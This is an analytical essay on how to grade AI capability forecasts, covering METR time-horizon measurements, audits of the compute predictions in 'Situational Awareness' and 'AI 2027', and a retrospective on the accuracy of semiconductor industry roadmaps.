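Many recent forecasts use METR's time horizon because it has no fixed maximum score. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, usually by paying people to do it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI model on every task several times and fits a curve to the results. With t as the human time, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to:

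chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it determines the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is ten hours, the 80% horizon is two and a half hours when β is 1 and one hour when β is 0.6.

METR's contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who works on a project every day. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon therefore refers to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and only on tasks like those in the test, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

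Fitting a single curve to tasks of every length can lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, that horizon fell to nine hours. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

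### Where the tests run out

A time horizon has no maximum score, but METR has a limited supply of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. About a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

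These gaps make the results for the best models very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. Using only METR's private tasks would have lowered the central estimate from 12 hours to about seven. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest reported horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be too long for METR to measure accurately. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she described her software forecasts as already much too conservative. Even with full access to a model, a judge could not then have gotten a reliable answer from METR about whether its horizon had passed 24 hours.

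METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them for an update in November. New tasks extend the measurable range but can also change the estimated trend. The January revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over the 7.4 doublings between one hour and one working month, that difference adds up to about eight months.

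The doubling time is still more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handles human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, that equals about five months of progress. The threefold error of a Confident compute estimate equals about eight months.

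The critic Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that AI has outgrown the tasks only at 50% reliability, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. Forecasters could therefore use the 80% horizon for longer, though it depends more on the shape of the curve than the 50% horizon does. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve raise the 80% horizon by as much as 100%, while they lower the 50% horizon by at most 35%.

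Ordinary benchmarks reach their ceiling more abruptly. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, and differences that small could be noise. Benchmark developers call this saturation. Saturation also makes forecast errors near the top of the scale look smaller than they are. The AI Digest respondents missed by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 20 on Cybench. In terms of the odds of success (the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks), they expected roughly a threefold improvement on both, but the odds improved 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified and 8.5-fold on Cybench. Faulty questions, which may make up 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified, also lower the highest score a model can realistically reach on it.

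### Spending and settings during a test

A model's score depends on how much compute it uses during the test, even when no figure for training compute is needed. METR limits the time and tokens a model can use, and checks whether it had enough of them. METR also chooses a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. When METR moved the same tasks to different testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of this was chance, but o3's scores fell by more than chance would explain.

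A forecast's resolution can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's internal test gave o3 about 25% on FrontierMath, but the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. A question on whether o3 would reach 20% would have resolved Yes using OpenAI's result and No using Epoch AI's. A benchmark's tasks may also change. OSWorld's developers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that the AI Digest survey covered.

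Cotra suggests letting an AI system spend about as much on a task as it would cost to pay a person to do it. Without such a rule, spending can vary widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Forecasters can at least specify the budget in advance, and an evaluator can record what the model used, neither of which is possible for the training compute of someone else's secret model.

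Secrecy can still affect how a forecast is judged, because companies have unreleased models that outsiders can't test. So a question about what AI "can do" is harder to resolve than one about the best published score. METR warns that its own results are not a complete record of the most capable models.

### Test tasks and real work

A forecaster may predict a score correctly and still be wrong about what it means for research or employment. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them automatically, they involve no other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR acknowledges these differences and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

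OpenAI's data on its own research suggest how large the difference is. The first two rows of the table give the estimated share of real research tasks that the company's AI agents completed in 2026. The last two come from fitting METR's curve to those shares, treating every task as having its group's middle length on a logarithmic scale.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
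| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. A forecast of rapid growth would look right by the 50% measure but wrong by the 80% measure. The 80% figures are especially rough because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also gives short 80% horizons, at nine minutes for Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

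Other evaluations had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Evaluating forecasts of automated research therefore requires testing models on research, even if benchmark scores are easier to obtain.

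### What a correct forecast leaves unexplained

A judge can decide whether a capability milestone was met without a compute figure if the question specifies the test, evaluator, budget and deadline, and the test still distinguishes between models at that level. But the result won't show whether the forecaster's reasons were sound.

Benchmark scores rose quickly in 2025. A forecaster who predicted this because they expected larger training runs would have been right, but for the wrong reason. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, found that the gains came largely from better training for reasoning, not larger runs.

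Short-term accuracy also gives little reason to trust one person's long-term forecasts over another's. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected this later.

Suppose one forecaster extends the time-horizon trend, and another derives the same trend from growth in compute. While compute keeps growing at its old rate, they make the same predictions and get the same scores. They disagree only about what would happen if that growth slowed, as in the projection where a slowdown at OpenAI delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. A judge could not tell from the outcome which of them was right without knowing whether compute growth had slowed.

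Inside access can provide some of this information. METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. In an analysis Naam summarises, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The two explanations may partly overlap, since a company can spend more on experiments and AI assistance without speeding up the growth of its training runs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most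 of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question from the published evidence.

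## Audits of two forecasts built on compute growth

A well-known real forecast resembles the invented one in which effective compute grows 10,000-fold by 2027, so that AI does a researcher's job. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, based the forecast on growth in effective compute. Ten months later the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that gives dates for training runs, benchmark scores and company revenues. Reviewers have since compared both forecasts with what happened.

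### What *Situational Awareness* predicted

Aschenbrenner expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, or one OOM a year together. That adds 4.8 OOMs between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's best guess was about five, or 100,000-fold. The growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been of similar size, and Aschenbrenner compared it to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. Another such step might produce a model as able as an expert.

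The essay adds another source of progress, unhobbling, which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, developers can let a model reason step by step or give it tools. On METR's tasks, the basic GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time. Later training and better tools raised the rate to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner thought such gains were hard to express in effective compute and left them out of the five OOMs.

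The range around the best guess runs from three to six OOMs, so anything from 1,000-fold to million-fold growth would fit. The starting point is also uncertain, because Aschenbrenner puts GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At half an OOM a year, that fivefold gap equals 17 months of growth. Anyone testing the forecast before 2027 has to look at the yearly rates.

### The audit of June 2025

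An independent auditor did this a year after the essay came out, using public data. For training compute, the auditor drew a line from GPT-4 upwards:

line = 2.1 × 10^25 × 10^(0.5 × t)

t is the number of years since GPT-4's release. A model's deviation is the base-10 logarithm of its estimated compute divided by the line's value on that date.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Line on that date | Deviation in OOMs |
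|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | −0.24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 | −0.76 |

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 fell 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs below the line. The auditor concluded that growth of half an OOM a year was still plausible. But the comparison omits OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which the auditor listed as frontier models, because no usable estimate existed for them. The conclusion also depends on whether the line describes the largest run or a typical leading model, because the largest run was above the line and most of the others were below it.

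To estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency, the auditor multiplied the savings from published techniques. The cautious estimates were factors of 1.5 for better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), 2 for mixture of experts and 1.2 for better data, which multiply to about 3.5. The most optimistic estimates gave about 10. The auditor spread these gains over "the 15 months since GPT-4" and got 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, which fits the forecast.

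That period looks like a mistake. The audit appeared 27 months after GPT-4's release, and it counts techniques published in late 2024 and 2025. Over 27 months the same multipliers give only 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year, so even the optimistic total falls short of Aschenbrenner's rate. Some of the techniques are also older than GPT-4. The high estimate for mixture of experts comes from a January 2021 paper, so OpenAI could already have used the idea in GPT-4. One reader of the audit objected that new optimisers often appear to offer large savings but rarely deliver them in big training runs. But the companies have surely found improvements they haven't published. The whole-model estimates described earlier are better evidence than a product of multipliers for separate techniques, and most of them put the gain at half an OOM a year or more.

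Unhobbling got the weakest test. The auditor graded it against half an OOM a year and estimated 0.56, with a range from 0.2 to 0.9, but admitted that the stacking of gains was not rigorous. Part of the evidence was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% through reinforcement learning. The auditor called this a 4.5-fold jump without any extra pre-training. That figure measures the rise in score, and to convert it into a gain in effective compute, the auditor would have needed to know how much pre-training compute produces the same rise.

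### Clusters, money and power

Aschenbrenner also forecast that the largest training cluster would grow from about 100,000 H100 chips in 2024 to a million in 2026. At a constant growth rate, that implies roughly 300,000 in mid-2025. The auditor found no confirmed training job on more than 100,000 to 150,000 chips and estimated that the trend was up to half an order of magnitude behind the forecast.

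Later data make the forecast look better. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 had the computing power of 200,000 H100s by February 2025, and a site that Amazon built for Anthropic reached 300,000 on 23 June. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 0.52 OOMs a year. A data centre can split its chips among several jobs, so a large site doesn't prove that anyone ran a job of that size. But these sites do remove most of the evidence that the hardware was late.

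The auditor judged investment, chip production and electricity use to be on schedule. Four large technology companies planned to spend about $320 billion in 2025, some of it on things other than AI, against a forecast of $300 billion for AI. The auditor estimated that AI accounted for 2.3% to 2.9% of the American electricity supply, close to the predicted 3%. That estimate is generous, because more than half of it was capacity that companies had contracted for but not yet switched on.

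### Whether Behemoth fell short

Behemoth is the largest miss in the audit, with a deviation of −0.76, but the auditor suggested that an underestimate of its compute could explain this. Epoch AI's figure of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP counts six operations per active parameter per token. The auditor argued that this was a lower bound because it omits optimiser updates, communication between chips, and "attention/reordering overhead". Multiplying the figure by two to six to account for these gives 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The deviation is then between −0.47 and +0.01, so at the upper end Behemoth is almost exactly on trend.

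Little of this overhead consists of arithmetic.

- An optimiser updates each parameter once per batch of text. If an update takes 20 operations for each of Behemoth's two trillion parameters, that is 4 × 10^13 FLOP. Processing a batch of ten million tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^19, so the updates add roughly two millionths.
- Communication between chips lowers utilisation and makes training slower, but it adds almost no FLOP.
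- Attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, does require extra arithmetic. As a share of the standard count, it comes to about layers × passage length × width / active parameters. Meta hasn't published Behemoth's dimensions, but with 100 layers, a width of 16,000 and passages of 8,000 tokens, the extra is 4%. Passages would have to average about 180,000 tokens for attention to double the total.

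The auditor took the factor of two to six from a paper about training models that don't fit in their chips' memory, which is a problem of storage and data transfer. Developers do sometimes save memory by calculating intermediate results twice, which adds about a third to the standard count of operations. Including that and the 4% for attention raises the estimate for Behemoth to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still 0.61 OOMs below the line.

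A simpler objection is that the line starts from an estimate for GPT-4 that doesn't include this overhead. If every training run has uncounted overhead of two to six times the standard count, GPT-4 had it too, and the whole line moves up along with Behemoth's estimate. The shortfall then returns to about 0.76 OOMs unless the overhead grew between the two models.

Behemoth was well below the line, at least according to the training plan Meta had disclosed by then. This is only limited evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, since one company's smaller run can't show that the frontier as a whole had slowed.

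### Later reviews of the same essay

A scorecard from mid-2026 marks growth in effective compute as "on track", but it relies on the June 2025 audit and adds no new measurement. It also describes individual models as scattered within half an order of magnitude of the trend, which leaves out Behemoth. At Aschenbrenner's rates, effective compute should have grown another tenfold in the year since the audit, but the scorecard's maker had not checked whether it did.

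An evaluation from March 2026 covered more of the essay, including competition with China and how well governments had prepared. Claude did most of the analysis, and a person supplied the prompts and presentation. The two reviews differ on Aschenbrenner's worst error. The scorecard's maker chose the claim that openly available models would fade, because the best of them were only three to six months behind. In the March evaluation, it was the forecast that revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, when it stood at $60 billion on the most generous count.

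The evaluator judged the revenue forecast harshly. Aschenbrenner expected revenue to double every six months, so a path reaching $100 billion at the end of June would pass through about $71 billion at the end of March. Revenue fell short of that path by 0.07 OOMs, much less than the deviations tolerated in the compute forecast. The evaluator softened the wording after a reader complained that an error of less than a factor of two seemed small. Todd reported that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion by July, although the 2025 auditor had compared the forecast with single companies.

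The figures given earlier for GPT-6 Astra update the compute half of the forecast. Aschenbrenner's line was at 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in September 2026. The press estimate for Astra of nearly 10^27 is about 0.1 OOMs below the line, and the range calculated from OpenAI's chip count runs from 0.3 OOMs below it to 0.3 above. Training compute therefore seems to have grown at close to the predicted pace for three and a half years.

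The software contribution to effective compute is far less certain. Over the same period, Aschenbrenner's rate implies a gain of 1.75 OOMs, while Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 times a year implies a gain of 1.1 to 5.9 OOMs. Because this range is so wide, a reviewer who calls effective compute "on track" is mostly reporting on training compute.

Aschenbrenner's capability claim has until the end of 2027, and a judge can decide it without any of these numbers.

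### *AI 2027* and the pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario by speed. A pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed that the forecast predicted. Suppose a forecaster expects some quantity to double every six months and so to quadruple in a year. If it only doubles in that year, reality has taken twelve months to cover what the forecast covered in six, and the multiplier is 0.5. For a quantity that grows exponentially:

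pace = log(actual / start) / log(predicted / start)

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gives an overall result of about 65%. Most compute items were roughly on pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, later than the predicted date of June.

The headline figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. If every item counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The difference is largely because seven of the 15 items concern compute. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%. The forecasters preferred the lower headline figure because their main uncertainty is what a given amount of compute can achieve, and they can track capability directly.

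The choice of average changes the dates considerably. In the scenario, which starts in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table shows that timetable stretched by each multiplier.

| Pace | Transition begins | Transition ends |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
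| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The forecasters then used the AI Futures Model described earlier to allow for slower future growth in compute and staff, which moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Two of the items show how much a multiplier can depend on what counts as the forecast. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error that the forecasters disclosed. A reader in 2025 would have taken the graph as the prediction, and by that standard progress was about a third slower than forecast.

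The other item, AI software R&D uplift, is the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. It scored worst, with a pace of 17% according to one critic. By February the forecasters had concluded that AI had been less useful in early 2025 than they thought when they wrote the scenario. Suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.2 to 1.4, and later decided that the true rise was from 1.05 to 1.23. Uplift would then have covered only 0.03 of the predicted 0.2 if measured from the original starting point, a pace of 15%, but 0.18, or 90%, if measured from the corrected one. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the grade was arguably too harsh.

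### The model with 10^27 FLOP

In late 2025 the scenario's leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, has a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP. It is building data centres that can train another with 10^28 FLOP. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) bases these training runs on projections of how many chips the industry would make, who would get them and how companies would use them.

When the AI Futures Project graded this prediction, its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, and that model came out before the scenario. If so, the largest run had hardly grown. But the forecasters reported "extremely wide uncertainty", because companies reveal so little that a larger run was hard to rule out.

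Even the training compute of their reference point, GPT-4.5, is uncertain. The 2025 audit of *Situational Awareness* implies that it took between 6 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, while another review from that year put it at about 4 × 10^26. By the lower estimates, Grok-3 had already used at least 3.5 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, and the group's best guess would be wrong if xAI counts as a leading company. By the higher estimate, the two runs used about the same amount.

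Company-wide data don't settle it either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's total computing power at the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. These figures can be used to grade a prediction about a company's total compute, but they are little help in grading one about its largest training run. At the speed per chip in Clark's calculation, a tenth of the fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^27 FLOP in about 85 days, so OpenAI would soon have been able to train the predicted model without interrupting most of its other work.

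*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from October 2025, had the same difficulty. It calls the prediction increasingly plausible, mainly because an unreleased OpenAI model had solved all twelve problems at a programming contest, but concedes that the model might have used less than 10^27 FLOP. The contest result is evidence of capability, and that capability could have come from better software as easily as from more compute.

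### The verdicts with a threefold error

Even an estimate that Epoch AI labels "Confident" can be off by a factor of three, which changes a deviation by 0.48 orders of magnitude. For *AI 2027*, the table treats GPT-4.5 as the largest training run of 2025 and uses the higher estimate of its compute, 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Verdict | Deviation as estimated | Compute three times higher | Compute three times lower |
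|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: Claude Opus 4 was below the line | −0.24 | +0.24 | −0.72 |
| *Situational Awareness*: Behemoth was below the line | −0.76 | −0.28 | −1.24 |
| *AI 2027*: nobody reached 10^27 FLOP in 2025 | −0.40 | +0.08 | −0.88 |

Only the verdict on Behemoth holds when the compute estimate is adjusted in either direction, and that estimate was already the least uncertain because Meta had disclosed the parameters and tokens. The other two verdicts reverse if the true figure is three times higher. Anthropic and OpenAI published neither the size nor the training data of the models concerned.

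The same error is large compared with the growth rate the audit was meant to test. Training compute rose by 0.39 OOMs a year from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4, according to the auditor's figures. If Opus 4's compute were three times higher, the rate would be 0.61 OOMs a year, or fourfold annual growth. If it were three times lower, the rate would be 0.17, or 1.5-fold growth. Two years of data from secretive companies can't distinguish Aschenbrenner's forecast from a much slower one, although three and a half years of data, with a disclosed chip count at the end, can distinguish them rather better.

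The overall grade of 65% for *AI 2027* depends less on what OpenAI was hiding than the verdict on the largest run does, because the forecasters gave compute so little weight. If the pace for the largest run went from zero to 100%, the mean over 15 items would rise by only about seven percentage points. With equal weight for each category, the rise would be smaller, perhaps three points if there are five categories.

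### Later grades

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which items are included and how they are averaged. Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast.

Some of this improvement may come from a change in the list. For the August grading, the forecasters dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, which included the model with 10^27 FLOP. Retiring old deadlines is reasonable, but SWE-bench Verified had been one of the slowest items. The forecasters also skipped a prediction about the compute of China's leading company because they had too little data. Comparing 65% with 75% therefore doesn't show how much of the rise came from faster progress.

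The newest assessment uses different evidence and reaches a very different answer. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. That matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. They estimate that this puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

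They now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, which the same calculation converts to an AI contribution of 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. The estimate also covers one company and one quantity, while the 65% was an average over many, so both can be right. AI's help with research was among the slowest items in the February grading, and it now appears to be the one ahead of schedule.

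### Objections to the grading

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and some of their qualitative verdicts look lenient. They accepted a prediction that companies would update models "frequently", though one reader had taken this to mean every day or week and gave it a B or B−. They also judged a prediction about coding agents that work through Slack and Teams to be right in spirit, although use of those channels was not especially large. They were less lenient with the numbers. They led with 65% when they could have led with 75% or 84%, and they kept the low grade for uplift.

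*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, is no stricter than the AI Futures Project's own assessment. It concludes that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September, "weeks, not months" late. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The reviewer credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% and Claude Opus 4.1 with 80%, using scores for which the model makes many attempts and another program picks the best. The AI Futures Project used Opus 4.1's ordinary score of 74.5% and called progress surprisingly slow. A commenter calculated that even the reviewer's scores had risen by two points a month instead of the predicted three.

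The choice of items is open to more serious criticism. One critic argued that uplift matters more than everything else on the list, since the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Benchmark scores and data centres could stay on schedule even if AI never did that. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had been rising about as steeply as predicted, from a lower level. The biggest miss in the August grading was public concern about AI, and the forecasters wondered whether they should have picked a different survey, or left the category out because public awareness doesn't make AI progress faster. Either change, made after they knew the result, would have improved their grade. When a reader questioned them about this, one of them agreed that outsiders should trust the chosen survey over the forecasters' impressions.

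A low multiplier may also be no evidence of poor judgement by the forecasters, because *AI 2027* was never their central expectation. One co-author explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but that his median had moved to 2028 while they were writing. Other team members had later medians, and the co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, which would mean about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

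Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out another reason to expect delays. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 40% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 30% chance of taking twelve. Adding up the most likely duration of each step gives 30 months, but the expected total is 66 months because a step can take much longer than three months but not less. Events would probably move at about 45% of the scenario's pace even if every probability was correct. One of the forecasters replied that they hadn't used this method throughout. They had mixed what felt most likely at each point with what made a plausible story overall, and the "most likely year" referred only to the arrival of a superhuman coder.

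That answer is fair, but it leaves the 65% hard to interpret. To tell a biased forecast from a deliberately fast scenario, an evaluator would need the probabilities the forecasters gave in April 2025 to slower and faster values of each item, but the scenario has only one number for each.

The early grades are also weak evidence about the dramatic part of the scenario. One sceptic in the same discussion expected events to diverge from the scenario only around the start of 2027, when its AI begins to do research without people. A forecaster who rejected that step could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025 and received nearly the same grade. The AI Futures Project wrote in February that even the evidence available by the end of 2026 would probably leave it unsure whether the transition would begin in 2027.

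## What semiconductor roadmaps got right and wrong

Chip makers published dated forecasts long before AI forecasters did. From 1992 to 2016, the semiconductor industry issued roadmaps with tables forecasting feature sizes, speeds and costs up to 15 years ahead. The 2001 tables end in 2016 and the 2007 tables in 2022, so anyone can now compare them with what companies built.

### How the roadmaps set their dates

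The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, coordinated the first national roadmap in 1992 and new editions in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 it invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, which led to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary*, 839 experts worked on that edition. Just over half came from chip makers, and most of the others from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes. The last edition came out in 2016, when only four companies still made the most advanced logic chips. The engineering society IEEE now runs a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS).

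An international committee first agreed on headline figures, such as the smallest feature size for each year. Working groups on lithography, wiring, packaging and other fields then determined what their technology would have to achieve. If the committee moved a headline date by a year, the figures that depended on it moved too by default. The tables were somewhat optimistic by design, because the committee based its headline figures partly on the business goal of keeping up the historical pace. It did this to offset the working groups' tendency to be cautious.

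A technology node originally stood for a physical dimension, the half-pitch of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern of wires. A new node meant reducing it to about 0.7 times its previous value. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, the same circuit then needs half the area. If a node takes T years:

half-pitch after one year = half-pitch now × 0.5^(1/(2T))

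A three-year cycle shrinks features by 10.9% a year, and a two-year cycle by 15.9%. After 15 years, features on the three-year cycle are 2.4 times as large as those on the two-year cycle.

The roadmap also needed a rule for when a node had arrived. In 2001 a company had to ship 10,000 chips a month made with production equipment, and a second company had to start production within three months. By 2009 the committee had dropped the volume requirement and accepted that the second company sometimes took longer. These rules worked like the resolution criteria of a forecasting question, and they changed while forecasts were still open.

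### Feature size

The 1994 roadmap assumed a new generation of chip technology every three years, but companies delivered one about every two. At the assumed pace, the industry would have gone from 350 nanometres (nm) in 1995 to about 180 nm in 2001. It announced 130 nm that year, so its pace multiplier was about 1.5.

The forecasters kept expecting the cycle to slow down again. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, a 2000 update, acknowledges that nodes were arriving at least a year earlier than the 1997 edition had projected. The 1999 edition had moved the 180 nm node up to 1999 but left 130 nm in 2002, projecting a three-year cycle from then on. The update moved 130 nm up to 2001 and again projected three-year cycles afterwards.

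Later evidence changed some of the recorded outcomes. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Executive Summary* (2009) cites industry surveys that found a two-year cycle from 250 nm in 1998 to 90 nm in 2004. That cycle puts 130 nm in 2002, a date the 1999 edition had given and the committee later abandoned as too slow. The 1994 edition was too pessimistic by either set of dates.

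The 2001 edition forecast feature size very accurately. It predicted a DRAM half-pitch of 90 nm in 2004, 65 nm in 2007 and 22 nm in 2016. The surveys confirmed the first date, and ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) lists 65 nm as that year's figure. In 2016 Samsung began mass-producing DRAM that the industry classed as 18 nm, slightly ahead of the 2001 forecast.

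The same edition forecast that the DRAM chips in production in 2007 would hold four gigabits, but they held two. Manufacturers had also chosen to make the chips about half as large as the forecasters expected. The forecast density was 2.35 gigabits per square centimetre, and the 2007 edition's figures imply about 2.3. The forecast was therefore off by a factor of two if judged by capacity, but almost exactly right if judged by density.

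Forecasts of gate length were less accurate. The gate is the part of a transistor that switches the current, and a shorter one switches faster. The 2007 edition forecast a gate length of 20 nm for processors in 2009, but the 2009 edition gave 29 nm. The target for 2016 rose from 9 nm to 15.3 nm between those editions.

### Clock frequency

A processor's clock frequency sets how many steps the processor takes per second. The 2001 edition forecast that clock frequency would rise about 21% a year and reach 28.8 gigahertz (GHz) in 2016. The table compares this forecast and the 2007 forecast with Intel's fastest chips. The first two figures in the last column come from *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005).

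| Year | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2007 edition (GHz) | Intel's fastest chips (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | | 2.0 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 | About 3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.2 | About 4 |
| 2022 | | 14.3 | 5.8 |

The 2001 forecast for 2016 was about seven times too high compared with Intel's chips, and more than five times too high even compared with IBM's faster mainframe processors. From 2001 to 2016, the pace multiplier for Intel's chips was only about a quarter.

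Short-range forecasts had looked accurate. In 2001, the trade site Design & Reuse reported that processor makers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the roadmap's 1999 edition had forecast for that year.

The committee's own baseline for clock frequency in 2007 was 4.7 GHz, which makes the 2001 forecast for that year 43% too high. The 2005 forecast is more open to argument, because the roadmap's figure refers to the fastest local clock on a chip, and parts of Intel's Pentium 4 ran at twice its advertised speed. A generous judge could have called that forecast correct on this basis.

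Until 2000 the forecasters expected clock frequency to double with each node. Faster transistors would supply a factor of 1.4, and dividing the processor's work into shorter steps would supply another 1.4. Designers were running out of ways to shorten the steps, so later editions relied on transistor speed alone, which was projected to rise about 17% a year. In 2007 the design group cut its forecast for clock frequency growth to 8% a year, citing the recent slowdown and the need to keep a chip's power below 200 watts. The group responsible for transistors kept its 17% target.

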